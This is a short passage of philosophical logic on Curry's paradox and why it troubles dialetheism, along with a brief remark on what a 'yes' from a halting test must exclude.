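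Curry's sentence, "If this sentence is true, then 1 = 0", is harder to accept than the liar. If we may infer B from A and "if A then B", then 1 = 0 follows from the sentence being true, even if it is also false. Dialetheists therefore have to treat it differently from the liar, for instance by weakening the rules for "if". Treating the two differently fits poorly with a principle of uniform solution, which requires the same kind of solution for the same kind of paradox.

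A "yes" from a halting test is useful only if it rules out the program running forever, and dialetheism makes that exclusion difficult to express.
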